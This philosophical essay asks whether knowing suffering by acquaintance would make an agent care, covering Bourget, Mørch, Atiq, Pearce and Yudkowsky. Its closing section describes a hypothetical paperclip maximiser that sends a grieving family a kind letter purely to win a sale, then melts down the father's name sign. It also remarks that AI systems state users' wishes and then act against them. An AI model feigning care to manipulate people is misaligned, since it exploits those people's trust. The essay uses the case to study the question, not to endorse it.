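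He finds the same gap in people's reactions to poverty. Hearing that millions of people die of it every year has little effect on most people, so charities send out photographs of individuals, which move people much more although they convey much less. Another example is a student who has checked every step of a proof and knows that the conclusion follows but doesn't see how. She goes through the steps again and again until she does.

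Bourget compares two theories of what changes in these cases. On the inferential theory, someone grasps a fact to the extent that her thought of it has the right connections to her other thoughts and to her intentions. Wilkenfeld's account belongs to this group. On the phenomenal theory, which Bourget defends, to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. (Mary still grasps what red is like when she is asleep, but only because she could bring it to mind again.)

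He first asks an inferentialist to say how much inference makes how much grasp. The obvious formula is

extent of grasp = consequences the thinker can infer ÷ all the consequences of the proposition

The formula gives everybody zero grasp of every proposition, because each proposition has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many. If the formula instead counts what an ideal reasoner could infer, everybody grasps every proposition perfectly.

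Bourget also argues that grasping something and being able to make the inferences can each occur without the other. He knows that the volume of the Sun is 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. He can infer that its radius is more than 100,000 kilometres, that he couldn't eat it and that it would make a bad tennis ball. But he doesn't feel that he grasps how big it is, and if the exponent were 19 instead of 18, nothing in his mind would be different. Anyone looking at a sheet of paper, however, grasps its shape completely, even if she is too weak at geometry to work out that two identical triangles would make the same shape.

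He also objects that if grasping a danger is just being disposed to act on it, then it would be circular to say that Jane stopped smoking because she finally grasped the danger. Yet that explanation seems informative.

One reply open to an inferentialist is that fear or sadness made Jane stop, and that her understanding did not change. Bourget accepts that this sometimes happens, but says it doesn't in the case he has in mind. He thinks the reply fails for the charity photographs, because the sympathy they arouse is what needs explaining. If people grasped the statistic and the photograph equally well, they would have to be wildly inconsistent to be moved only by the photograph. He finds that implausible, though many readers will think people are that inconsistent.

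The problem with the formula arises only if one counts every consequence. Wilkenfeld counts the inferences that are useful in a given context, and there may be only a few dozen of those. Bourget has a similar difficulty. He tried to define partial grasp as having an experience with a similar content, but could not say how similar the content had to be. He eventually denied that grasping at a given moment comes in degrees, although people talk as if it did.

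The inferentialist can also say more about the Sun. Bourget's later paper, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, describes a twelve-year-old, Tara, who has read that the Sun's volume is 1.3 million times the Earth's. She believes it and can reason well about it, but she only grasps it when she finds a drawing of the two to scale. The cube root of 1.3 million is about 109, so a row of 109 Earths would stretch across the Sun. Tara could have worked that out before, but the drawing lets her see roughly how many it would take without calculating. If speed matters to understanding, as it does on Yudkowsky's definition, the drawing may have helped her in a way an inferentialist can explain.

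Mary's case is harder to explain in this way. She does gain one new connection, because seeing a tomato can now lead her to think that it is red. But Bourget expects her to get worse at reasoning about colours at first, because seeing them would be so distracting. If so, an inferentialist must either give that one connection enormous weight or deny that her grasp has improved much.

Bourget admits that the phenomenal theory doesn't obviously fit every case either. In one of his examples, Annie knows what happens in slaughterhouses but gives up meat only after visiting one. In another, a philosophy student can, after years of training, finally hold a whole complicated claim in her mind and see that it is true. He says it isn't obvious what changes in consciousness go with the better grasp in these cases. Michaela McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, sides with Bourget but suspects that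 the two camps may be talking about different things.

McSweeney also thinks that having an experience is not enough for grasping. In her version of the story, Mary is so overwhelmed by colour that she is only terrified, and does not connect what she sees with anything she knows. McSweeney compares her to someone who has become an expert on agaves from books without pictures, and who can list the differences between two species but can't tell which is which when she sees them. On McSweeney's view, to grasp a fact is to match one's thought of it with an experience of what the thought is about. A lifelong migraine sufferer who had never connected her headaches with the illness she read about would then be missing something too, although her phenomenal knowledge might be excellent.

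It is also unclear how much of this applies to non-human minds. Bourget says that the phenomenal theory can't by itself explain why grasping a fact helps people act on it. He explains this using theories on which a conscious thought is one that the whole brain can use in reasoning and making decisions. An agent might be built so that everything it knows is available in this way, whether or not it is conscious. The paperclip maximiser already gives a million paperclips exactly a million times the weight of one, without needing a photograph of a paperclip. Perhaps Jane needed a vivid experience only because people are bad at acting on what they know.

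### Why people avoid pain

On the predictive account, someone who understands a thing should be able to explain it as well as predict it. Mørch argues that people who have never felt pain are missing an explanation, so her argument is the most direct challenge to the account.

Mørch thinks that when Mary burns her hand, she learns what pain is like and also why people avoid it. She already knew that they avoid it, and she could trace the process from the nerve endings to the muscles. But each step in that explanation depends on a law of nature, and scientists can explain some laws by deeper ones but not the fundamental laws of physics. Mørch thinks Mary's new explanation, that people avoid pain because it feels like *this*, needs no further support. Someone who has just burned her hand will not ask why that feeling would make people avoid pain.

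Mørch's other character, Maya, has never felt pain and, unlike Mary, has not been taught that people avoid it. When she steps on a nail, she can immediately predict that she will try to avoid this feeling in future, and that anyone else who has it will do the same unless they have a reason not to. People usually need many observations to discover a regularity, but Maya needs only one. She may not even need to see herself avoid the pain. Suppose she is so curious about it that she holds on to an electrified wire until somebody turns off the current. She would still know that without her curiosity she would have let go.

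To show that this is more than a lucky guess, Mørch asks whether pain could have had the opposite effect. Anyone can imagine billiard balls passing through each other, but she thinks nobody can imagine an agony that attracts people purely by the way it feels. She allows for people who put up with pain for some further purpose, and for those who no longer try to avoid it because they think they can't. She also limits her claim to unpleasant pain, because some patients report pain that doesn't bother them.

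She uses this to argue against physicalism, but it bears on the predictive account whether or not physicalism is true. Maya's prediction is not much of a problem for that account. It shows that one experience can replace many observations, but the doctor who has never felt pain can make the same prediction from her textbooks. Maya also can't tell from her own foot who else is having the same feeling, so she needs evidence about other people, as the doctor does.

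Explanation is more of a problem for the predictive account. Its defenders can point out that the doctor can explain much that Maya can't, such as why morphine works and why a person's hand jerks back from a stove before it hurts. They can add that chemists understand chemical reactions although nobody can explain the fundamental laws of physics, so an explanation can leave further questions open. These are good points, but they don't show that the doctor's understanding is complete. If Mørch is right, having felt pain lets people answer a question about human behaviour in a way that no amount of reading could. Defenders of the predictive account would then have to say either that this answer is not really an explanation or that people can understand pain without it.

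Perhaps it only feels like an explanation. Infants seem to expect that one object can move another only by touching it. Evolution may have given them this expectation, and may have given people a similar one about pain. Mørch replies that adults can imagine one object moving another from a distance, but can't imagine agony being attractive however hard they try. But people who try probably start by remembering a pain, and the memory may bring some of the aversion with it. In that case, their failure would be evidence about human memory rather than about what pain must do.

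Mørch considers a related idea, that Mary's new concept of pain contains a copy of the experience. She objects that a copy could not explain anything the original did not. That is true, but a copy might still make Mary feel that she had an explanation. Bourget agrees that the feeling of understanding something is different from understanding it.

### Whether acquaintance is knowledge

Someone could agree that Mary gains acquaintance with red and still deny that she gains any knowledge. Atiq answers an objection, taken from Farkas, that "knowledge" would be a gerrymandered category if it included acquaintance with things as well as knowing truths and knowing how to do things. Many philosophers think knowledge is an achievement. People who know the way to the station haven't just guessed it, and people who know how to swim don't stay afloat by luck. But a person with normal eyesight only has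 to open her eyes to be acquainted with red.

Giustina replies that knowledge is already a mixed category. Most philosophers think knowing how to do something is different from knowing truths, and it doesn't seem to be simply an ability either, since a guitarist who has lost both hands may still know how to play a song. If the category can include know-how, adding acquaintance would have little downside.

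Atiq replied in 2021 that whether acquaintance is called "knowledge" matters less than how valuable it is. People value knowledge for its own sake, and he argues that acquaintance has the same kind of value. He supports this with the philosopher David Chalmers's thought experiment about a Garden of Eden, where apples are simply and perfectly red and people are directly aware of their redness, without any light waves or brain processes in between. Eden seems a wonderful place for anyone who wants to know the world, yet its inhabitants probably know fewer truths than we do, because Eden has no hidden particles to discover. Atiq explains its appeal by saying that they are acquainted with everything there is. Chalmers told him he agreed about Eden's appeal but wasn't sure "knowledge" was the right word for it.

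Atiq also denies that valuable things of one kind must have something else in common. Friendship and pleasure both make a person's life go better, and nobody has a neat theory of why. He admits that this part of his case is brief. Anyone who doesn't already feel the attraction of Eden will probably not find it persuasive. (He has a further reason for wanting acquaintance to count as knowledge, which is that it would let him explain indifference to other people's suffering as a kind of ignorance.)

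The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a different objection, which John McDowell later developed. Nes's *Acquaintance, Conceptual Capacities, and Attention* summarises it as the claim that perception can be a source of knowledge only if it already involves conceptual capacities. A newborn may see a patch of red, but she can't classify it, compare it with anything or draw conclusions from it, so it is hard to say what she has come to know.

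Atiq is willing to accept that acquaintance is valuable only in someone who can also think about what she is aware of, but he denies it follows that only the thinking is valuable. A painting might not be beautiful if there were nobody to appreciate it, but people admire the painting, not their own presence. If he does accept that the value of acquaintance depends on the ability to think, however, he can't agree with Giustina about the creatures that have feelings but no beliefs. She thinks they know their own feelings, whereas on his view their acquaintance would have no value as knowledge.

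Atiq returned to the subject in *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance* (2026), where he answers what he calls the normativity objection. According to this objection, acquaintance doesn't seem to be the right sort of state to be knowledge, because it doesn't have to meet standards as beliefs do. People can criticise someone for believing something on poor evidence, but not for the way red looks to her. Atiq replies that acquaintance consists partly in attention, which people direct for reasons and can direct well or badly. For example, a wine taster succeeds at something when she concentrates and notices the faint taste of cork, and fails when her mind wanders.

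This brings acquaintance closer to the idea of knowledge as an achievement. In 2021 Atiq rejected the comparison between knowledge and points earned in a game, and stressed that people become acquainted with colours effortlessly. The new answer is probably better, but it makes knowledge by acquaintance harder to get. If it requires attention, someone who forgets a pain during an absorbing conversation does not know the pain during that time, even if it goes on hurting. A patient who has spent years learning to keep her mind off a bad back would know her pain in this sense only when she noticed it.

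## Would an agent that truly knew suffering have to care?

Pearce had argued in 2013 for something close to Atiq's idea that indifference to suffering is a kind of ignorance. In comments collected on HedWeb, he said it made no sense to speak of understanding extreme distress while being indifferent to it, because "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience itself".

### Pearce's argument

Pearce thought a representation could be more or less faithful, and that people fall well short of fully representing what it is like to be a frightened cow. He thought evolution explains why. Everyone feels they are at the centre of the world, because ancestors who felt that way looked after themselves and their children. Pearce called this an egocentric bias and thought an ideally rational agent would correct for it, much as astronomers stopped placing the Earth at the centre of the universe.

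Jane feels her own wish for a burger vividly and can only dimly imagine what the cow wants. Pearce thought she would be wrong to treat this difference in vividness as a difference in importance. He compared her to a woman wondering whether to spend her pension savings early. The woman can't feel the wishes of the pensioner she will become, but it would be irrational to ignore them.

The comparison should trouble anyone who cares about her own old age, but it has less force against an agent that cares about nobody, including itself. The paperclip maximiser has no egocentric bias to correct, since it would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips in total.

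Pearce's other examples concern what happens when people do share a feeling, or fail to. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone touch another person. Pearce asked why such people don't wantonly harm each other, and imagined a superintelligence that shared everyone's perspective in the same way. He also considered people who enjoy watching others squirm. He thought the sight makes their brains release opioids, the body's own morphine-like chemicals, which give their picture of the victim a pleasant colouring that the victim's experience doesn't have. A masochist who enjoys a video of somebody suffering against her will misrepresents her for the same reason. Similarly, surgeons can stimulate a patch of cortex so that everything seems funny, and a father in that state might laugh as his child drowned. (Masochists who enjoy their own pain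 were no problem for Pearce, who said that a drug to block the opioids would spoil their fun.)

The masochist is mistaken if he thinks the woman in the video feels as he does, but a bully need not make that mistake. He would be disappointed to learn that his victim was enjoying herself, so his pleasure seems to depend on getting her feelings right. The maximiser has no opioids to distort its understanding either. Like a weather map of a heatwave, its representation of agony could be accurate without sharing the quality it represents.

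Pearce would answer that the map leaves out how the heat feels. His argument therefore requires both that a complete representation of agony be agonising and that an agent in agony over someone else's pain be moved to relieve it. He accepted that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn cows and humans into paperclips with no insight into what this was like for them, but he denied that an agent with that insight would do it.

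### Whether a fact can compel every mind

Yudkowsky read Pearce at sixteen and used to agree with him, but later decided that the view rested on a mistake about minds, which he described in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). He argued that because a mind is a physical system, an engineer could take any mind that accepts an argument and build a nearly identical one that rejects it.

Yudkowsky concluded that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds". He imagined a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts to signal agreement. The engineer installs a trapdoor beneath it, and when the transistor is about to signal agreement, a little grey man climbs out and changes the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is.

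He thought the same was true of learning from evidence. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. By Laplace's rule of succession,

probability that the next ball is red = (red balls so far + 1) ÷ (draws so far + 2) = 5/7

Another mind could start with different assumptions about the barrel, follow Bayes's rule just as strictly, and arrive at 2/7, so the draws alone don't determine the answer.

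Yudkowsky also argued that any claim about all the minds an engineer could specify in a trillion bits has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false. This argument is weaker than the story of the grey man, because a claim can be true of every case no matter how many cases there are. For example, all of the infinitely many even numbers are divisible by two. Likewise, if being moved by agony is part of knowing it, then every mind that knows agony is moved by it.

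Pearce could therefore say that a mind with a grey man inside doesn't really know agony. He could add that he was relying on an experience, which may move a mind when no argument can. But an engineer could also put the grey man between the experience and the agent's movements. Yudkowsky told Pearce that he needed some stage at which a fact determines what a mind does, however the mind is built. He complained that Pearce couldn't explain step by step how such a mind would make decisions.

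Yudkowsky still thought a universe full of happiness was better than one full of paperclips. He thought the maximiser could correctly work out what he meant by "better" but would have no interest in the answer.

### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion, thought much of the dispute belonged to the philosophy of mind and computer science rather than to ethics. He reduced it to two questions:

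- Can a feeling be separated from its motivational role? For example, could someone undergo anguish without wanting it to stop, or want it to stop without being at all inclined to stop it?
- Does complete factual knowledge of a creature require undergoing its states, or could an agent represent them fully in some other way?

Pearce's argument assumes that anguish is inseparable from its effect on motivation and that full knowledge of suffering requires feeling anguish. If either assumption is wrong, an agent could know everything about agony and remain unmoved.

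Even if Pearce is right about both, the motive might have no effect. A commenter called Kawoomba pointed out that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a suffering person might itself suffer, so that part of the maximiser would be in pain. Another commenter replied that this part would have no control over the maximiser's plans or movements. So a sandboxed simulation might contain real suffering without influencing what the agent does.

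Pearce's obvious answer is that the simulated person suffers and the maximiser doesn't. He would then have to explain what makes a feeling the agent's own. If a feeling is the agent's own only when it can influence the agent's choices, then it is true by definition that agents are moved by their own agony. But an engineer could then prevent a maximiser from having agony of its own by leaving the sandbox closed.

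Philosophers have imagined cases that bear on whether a feeling can occur without the motive that usually accompanies it. David Lewis described a man whose pain feels like anyone else's but has none of the usual causes or effects, though some philosophers deny that such a state would be pain. Galen Strawson described the Weather Watchers, conscious creatures that contemplate the weather all their lives without trying to do anything. If a Weather Watcher could be in pain, then a creature could be in pain without trying to escape it.

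Mørch replies that even observing the weather may take some mental effort, and she is willing to limit her claim about pain to creatures that can act. The maximiser can act, so her claim would still cover it if it felt pain. But she claims only that pain makes its subject *try* to avoid it. She finds it much easier to imagine the trying having no effect on the body, and an engineer would want to intervene at that link between trying and the body.

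Some patients seem to feel pain without minding it. Many philosophers conclude from the possibility of such cases that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that this doesn't follow. He thinks pain could be harmless when nobody dislikes it and still be bad in ordinary cases because of how it feels. Pearce could therefore concede that the sensation of pain can occur without distress, and make his claim about the distress instead.

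### Wanting without liking

Pearce himself brought up evidence that feelings and motives can occur without each other. Yudkowsky had suggested that happiness seems desirable because the brain represents its own motivation to pursue it. Pearce asked whether a mind without motivation would then be incapable of bliss. He had heard that heroin produces bliss without desire. He added that drugs acting on opioid receptors in two small regions of the brain could produce bliss even with the dopamine system disabled, and that boosting dopamine while blocking opioids could produce desire without pleasure.

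The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson draw a distinction of this kind. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* summarises their work, "wanting" depends on large and robust brain systems that include dopamine pathways, while "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine. They use "wanting" to mean a craving triggered by cues, such as the one a smoker may feel on seeing a lighter. This differs from wanting to achieve a goal, such as giving up smoking, which the same smoker may want very much.

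The chemistry is more complicated than Pearce suggested. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* reports a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of two drugs. Amisulpride, which reduces dopamine signalling, had no robust effect on behaviour. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, reduced how much people wanted rewards, so opioids seem to matter for wanting too. But it had no matching effect on how much people liked the rewards, so the trial still supports the distinction between wanting and liking.

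The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls is more sceptical of the separation, which *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls "apparent". In his theory, when genes specify something as a reward, that one specification both makes an animal work to get it and produces the emotion when it arrives.

Yudkowsky gave Pearce two tentative answers. The first was that heroin might produce no desire while it lasts, but thinking of it later makes the user want more, since otherwise it would not have reinforced anything. The second was that a "superBuddhist" who had lost all capacity for desire would also have lost the capacity for happiness. Other people might still envy him, because they would imagine his state with their own desires intact.

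Oddly, each man defended a claim that helped his opponent. Pearce held that bliss can occur without desire, but if so, an agent could be acquainted with bliss and have no urge to produce more of it. Yet he had suggested that a maximiser might trade all its paperclips for bliss once it discovered what bliss was. Yudkowsky tied happiness to motivation much more closely, but this didn't weaken his argument, because his maximiser represents happiness without experiencing it.

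Pearce could limit his claim to suffering. Someone in perfect bliss may have nothing left to want, but it is hard to see how someone could be in agony without wanting it to stop. Experiments on rewards don't show otherwise. This supports the claim that agony always matters to the person who has it, but Pearce still needs to show that it would matter to anyone else who knew about it.

### What a first pain teaches

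In *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009), Guy Kahane adapts the story of Mary to argue that someone who had never felt pain would gain normative knowledge by feeling it. Normative knowledge is knowledge of what is good or bad, or of what people have reason to do. As Mørch describes Kahane's view, this person would learn why pain is bad and why they shouldn't inflict it on others.

Kahane was arguing against internalism about reasons, the theory that what people have reason to do depends on what would motivate them. Before her first burn, the doctor who can't feel pain could know everything about her own motives, including how desperate she would be to get her hand under a cold tap. If facts about her reasons were just facts about her motives, she would have nothing left to learn about her reasons. But like Mary, she does seem to learn something when she has the experience herself.

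Internalists can borrow the replies that physicalists make about red. They can say that the doctor may have found a new way to think about a reason she already knew she would have, or that she may have gained an ability, such as the ability to condemn cruelty with real feeling. Mørch thinks such replies may work better against an argument about value than against her own argument about why people avoid pain.

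Chalmers suggested a blunter reply, which is to deny that there are any moral facts to learn. He thought we can't deny our experiences as easily, because having an experience compels us to accept that it exists, and nothing similar compels us to accept moral facts. Kahane answered that being in pain does compel us to accept that pain is bad. This is persuasive about one's own pain while it lasts. Someone with her hand on a hot stove is unlikely to doubt that the pain is bad for her. But to conclude that she shouldn't burn anyone else, she also has to accept that other people's pain is like hers and that it matters. The doctor accepted both long before she felt any pain herself.

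Learning that pain is bad is also different from being motivated by that knowledge. Kahane thinks people can have reasons that don't depend on what would motivate them. If he is right, an agent might recognise such a reason and still not act on it, so his argument could succeed without showing that the maximiser would care.

### From awareness to aversion

Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, tries to supply the missing motive. He wants an argument that could convince someone who thinks morality is a fraud, so he doesn't assume there are any moral facts and starts from claims about perception. Suppose Ben is suffering and Anna is not. The argument has four steps.

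1. To suffer is to be directly aware of a pain and of a felt aversion to that pain.
2. Ben's pain and aversion are distinct from everyone else's, however alike they may feel. Anna's own past headaches have not acquainted her with his.
3. Nothing in the feeling of an aversion marks it as belonging to one particular person.
4. So if Anna were directly aware of Ben's pain and of his aversion to it, she would experience the aversion as her own. She would therefore be averse to Ben's pain.

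Atiq says this would be true of any possible subject. He acknowledges that the definition in step 1 is a stipulation, though he doesn't think it arbitrary. The argument relies heavily on it because, on this definition, Anna doesn't know Ben's suffering unless she is aware of his aversion as well as his pain. The definition also treats an aversion as something a person can perceive, with an intensity and a felt force, much as she perceives a colour. Philosophers who think that being in pain consists only in representing damage to the body would not accept this.

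For step 3, Atiq begins with David Hume, who looked inside himself for a self and found only perceptions such as heat, cold, love and hatred. Atiq needs only a weaker claim. He allows that people may be aware of themselves as the subjects of their experiences, as long as no individual ache contains a mark of its owner. To support this, he asks readers to imagine two people who share part of a brain and feel a single headache. Each would experience it as hers. If the headache contained a mark of its owner, it would be hard to imagine two people sharing it.

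Some readers may find it hard to imagine anyway. Atiq thinks this is because a headache seems to need somebody to feel it, whereas the red of an autumn leaf doesn't seem to need anyone to see it. But it doesn't follow that the headache needs one particular person, just as a bus needs a driver but can be driven by anyone qualified.

Step 4 is harder to defend. If aversions carry no mark of whose they are, Anna couldn't tell from the feeling alone that this one was Ben's, but that doesn't make it hers. Looking at a red tomato doesn't turn a person red, so why should being aware of an aversion make a person averse? Atiq answers that being aware of an aversion is enough to have it, in a sense that concerns only what one feels. This is plausible if "averse" means feeling averse. But Atiq distinguishes the felt aversion from a disposition to act, which he says one doesn't know by acquaintance.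 So Anna would feel the pull of Ben's wish for relief but might not hold it as a value.

Atiq therefore adds three conditions to the claim that Anna must relieve Ben's suffering: she intends to go on knowing what he feels, her aversion to the pain outweighs her other desires, and she wants the necessary means to her ends. Without these conditions, he claims only that she would feel some motivation to help. The paperclip maximiser is very good at finding means to its ends, but no aversion to pain would outweigh its desire for paperclips.

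If being aware of a desire is enough to share it, people could come to share bad desires too. Anna would want to hurt people if she were directly aware of a torturer's desires. Atiq replies that she would be like a utilitarian, who gives some weight to everybody's desires and finds that the urgent needs of others outweigh the torturer's. He adds that cruel desires probably depend on ignorance of what the victims feel. His first reply depends on how many people have the cruel desire. A bear-baiting may have a thousand spectators and only one bear, so the spectators' combined desires might outweigh the bear's.

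Atiq concedes that nobody has ever been directly aware of another person's pain, and such awareness may be impossible. He thinks the impossibility can still explain something, just as Sam may fail to win the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, because the theorem he was working on is impossible to prove. But a devoted nurse lacks direct awareness of other people's pain as much as a callous one does, so this lack can't explain the difference between them. Atiq accepts this, and suggests that the same ignorance also explains why ordinary decent people do less than morality may demand.

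### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins, and a band of neural tissue connects one twin's thalamus to the other's. They may come closer than anyone else to feeling each other's pain. When one gets hurt, both cry. In one film clip, Krista says that her sister has a headache, and immediately both girls howl at the same moment.

Another time, the twins fell while sledging. Krista said she had felt her sister's pain but that it didn't hurt her. Taken literally, this is a counterexample to step 4, because she was aware of the pain without being averse to it. But their mother said that both girls eventually cried, and Krista agreed that she was crying because her sister had hurt her bottom. Atiq thinks it more likely that Krista felt a milder pain, or that the connection between their brains did not carry all the emotional information, though he isn't sure what to make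 of the case.

Krista could say whose headache it was, which raises a difficulty for step 3. She may have judged by where she felt it. Atiq allows that Anna might feel Ben's pain outside her own body and still feel it as her own. People with a phantom extra arm can similarly feel pain in a limb they don't have.

A thorough study of the twins might not settle the matter either, and Atiq and Duncan explain why in *I Feel Your Pain*. "The same pain" can mean one pain that two people both have, or two separate pains that feel alike, and either kind of sharing may be complete or partial. Many philosophers hold that experiences with different owners are always different experiences, so even twins who shared the relevant brain tissue could not have a single pain. If brain states determine whether experiences are the same, the twins might be able to have one, but they would have to share enough processing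 to have a single pain without sharing so much that they were really one person.

### Compassion as a way of perceiving

Colin Marshall argues that ordinary compassion can put one person in touch with another's suffering, even though they don't share a brain. He defends this in a book that Adam Lerner reviews in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Compassionate Moral Realism*. Marshall says someone is in touch with a property of an object if the object has that property and she has a representation in which the object appears to her and the property is revealed. In his version of the Mary story, Mary sees a distant rose without any colour but sees the tip of her own nose as the same red as the rose. The rose's colour is revealed to her, but in the wrong place, so she is not in touch with the redness of the rose.

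Marshall then imagines three people who come across a wombat with its leg in a steel trap. Rahman finds the sight painful and wants to help, while Rupert watches with cool curiosity. Ruphurt feels an excruciating pain in his own leg, just like the wombat's, although he knows that his leg is fine. Marshall thinks only Rahman is in touch with the wombat's pain. He relies on a theory that pain is a kind of command. The wombat's pain commands it to change what is happening in its foot, and Rahman's compassion commands him to change the same thing. Ruphurt's pain gives a command about his own leg, so he is like Mary with her red nose.

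This would explain why compassion leads people to help the sufferer, but Lerner objects that commands are neither true nor false, so it is unclear how a command could represent the wombat accurately. Marshall responds by embedding the command in a description, something like "to heed the demands of the wombat's pain, you must do this". Lerner replies that Ruphurt could embed his own pain in a description too, by believing that *this* is how it feels to be the wombat. Ruphurt would then know the pain better than Rahman does, but might want only to be rid of the ache in his leg.

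Lerner also doubts that real compassion is much like the suffering it responds to. He cites studies in which the emotions that led people to help were often slightly pleasant, and research that found little overlap between the brain circuits for feeling pain and those for seeing others in pain.

Marshall thinks being in touch with things has irreplaceable value. He compares two versions of a blind woman, Leila. One knows the layout of a room and can imagine it, and the other perceives it through echoes. If his only desire were to grasp the world, he would rather be the Leila who perceives the room. Many people would agree. But most of us don't feel deprived for never having perceived every blade of grass on a lawn. Being in touch with suffering seems more important than that because suffering matters morally, and Marshall can't assume this if he is trying to give people a reason to be moral.

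He uses the same idea to define something as objectively bad if anyone in touch with it would feel averse to it. By this standard, the wombat's agony is bad whatever a paperclip maximiser thinks. But a maximiser that was not in touch with the agony could agree that it was objectively bad and still leave the wombat in the trap.

### Aversion to a pain and concern for its owner

Suppose that Anna is aware of Ben's pain and feels averse to it. She can either help Ben or end her own awareness of his pain. People with a toothache don't face this choice, because a toothache that nobody feels is not a toothache. But Ben's pain can continue after Anna stops feeling it, and it is not obvious that her aversion itself would favour helping him. A nurse with mirror-touch synaesthesia, for example, could relieve her own discomfort by looking away from the patient.

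Atiq asks Marshall why, if compassion is valuable because it teaches people what pain is like, someone who has learned this shouldn't just walk away. Atiq's own solution is a virtue he calls intellectual courage, a willingness to hold on to uncomfortable knowledge out of a desire to know things for their own sake. If Anna asked a neuroscientist to switch off her access to Ben's mind, she would be like a man who refuses to open a letter from the hospital. Helping Ben would end her discomfort and still let her know what he is feeling.

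Since nobody has such access, Atiq thinks empathy can take its place. Anna feels distress of her own and imagines it as Ben's. If she helps him instead of taking a pill to stop her distress, she shows the same courage. Atiq thinks a kind person does better than a callous one in this respect, although neither is acquainted with Ben's pain.

But a desire for knowledge doesn't always motivate an agent to help. Mørch's Maya held on to an electrified wire because she wanted to study the pain. If Anna were as curious about Ben's pain, she would have a motive to prolong it.

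Atiq's answer also depends on why someone turns away. People constantly lose acquaintance with things by looking at something else, and he doesn't think they are cowards for it. He thinks the vice is turning away because the knowledge is hard to bear. By this standard, a maximiser that ignored Ben because he had no bearing on paperclips would be showing a lack of interest rather than cowardice. Atiq could still say that it was missing something, which is mainly what he wants to establish about indifferent people. He doesn't claim that learning this would make them care.

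Lerner describes a drug, the Intention-Stopper, that lets people feel compassion but temporarily prevents them from acting on it. Someone who wanted to know suffering without having to act on her compassion could take it before visiting a hospital. Marshall can say that she would not be functioning well, since her feelings would not affect what she did. But before the visit she doesn't yet feel compassion, so she may have no desire for the drug to frustrate. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that most philosophers doubt people have an independent reason to keep their actions consistent with their feelings. An engineer who wanted a maximiser to feel suffering without being distracted from its work could build it with a permanent version of the drug's effect.

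Atiq argues that Anna need not be selfish if she helps Ben in order to end a pain that she feels herself, because a selfish choice essentially refers to the person choosing. Susan, for example, is selfish if she wants a scientific breakthrough to be hers and hopes that none of her colleagues will make one. Anna may only want *this pain* to stop, without thinking about whose it is.

That is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but if Anna gives no thought to whose pain it is, she isn't showing concern for Ben either. His death would also end the pain, and an agent moved only by aversion to the pain would have no reason to prefer giving him morphine. Someone who cared about Ben would also mind if his friends were lying to him, even if he never found out. Atiq accepts that knowing what people feel would not necessarily stop anyone from wronging them in ways they can't feel. He claims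 to have explained the motive for only one duty, which is to relieve suffering.

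## What each account implies for an agent with other goals

Imagine a paperclip maximiser wants to buy a wire factory. The owner died three weeks ago and left it to his widow and their two children. The son would like to sell. The daughter won't let anyone clear her father's desk. The widow could part with the business, but she can't bear to see her husband's name come down from over the gate.

The maximiser expects the factory to produce 40 million paperclips a year for ten years, and it has to predict what the family will do. If it makes an offer now, it gives them a 10% chance of accepting, and if they refuse they will never deal with it again. If it sends a letter of condolence, waits a year and then promises to keep the name, the chance of a sale rises to 70%, at the cost of a year's production:

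offer now: 0.1 × 400 million = 40 million paperclips

wait a year: 0.7 × 360 million = 252 million paperclips

So it writes a kind letter and waits. Once it owns the factory, it melts down the sign, because the steel will make a few thousand more paperclips. The family's grief affected its choice only through the 10% and 70% figures.

### Four positions

If accurate prediction is enough for understanding, the maximiser understood this family very well. If the son thought his mother would sell by Easter, the maximiser probably understood the family better than he did.

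Another view is that we understand people by imagining or simulating their states. To understand grief this way, the maximiser needs a mechanism that can produce a similar state. Whether the imagined grief affects its goals depends on how well it keeps that state separate from its decisions.

Those who think understanding requires acquaintance can disagree about whether that understanding would change what an agent does. Some would say the maximiser could feel grief, know exactly what the widow was going through, and melt the sign anyway. Pearce would say that a maximiser that melted the sign never understood what losing it would be like for her.

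| Position | Can the maximiser understand the family's values? | Would that change its goals? | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction suffices | Yes | No | Predictors who have never grieved do as well as those who have | They keep making errors that no description corrects |
| Understanding is imagining or simulating | Only if it has or builds a suitable mechanism | No, if it keeps the simulation separate | People who lose an emotion stop recognising it in others | People without the emotion recognise it equally well by reasoning |
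| Acquaintance is required but does not motivate | Only if it has felt grief or something like it | No | People feel suffering fully and are unmoved | Unmoved people turn out not to feel it fully |
| Acquaintance is required and motivates | Not while it remains indifferent | Yes | Unmoved people turn out not to feel it fully | People feel suffering fully and are unmoved |

No experiment can refute the first position if its defenders offer it as a definition. Data can only show whether an agent that has never grieved can meet that definition. The last two positions should be easier to test because they make opposite predictions about the same people. The test requires a defender of the fourth position to say in advance how he would recognise someone who didn't fully feel the suffering. AI systems that state their users' wishes correctly and then act against them don't refute the fourth position,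 since its defender can say that they feel nothing.

### Simulating other people

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how people predict each other. Supporters of the "theory-theory" think everyone uses an unspoken theory of psychology to work out what others will do. Supporters of simulation theory think people mostly use their own minds as the model. A chess player can imagine playing her opponent's side, decide on a move, and expect him to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) says we don't need to know what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them". The article adds that this kind of empathy implies no sympathy or benevolence; the chess player puts herself in her opponent's place in order to beat him.

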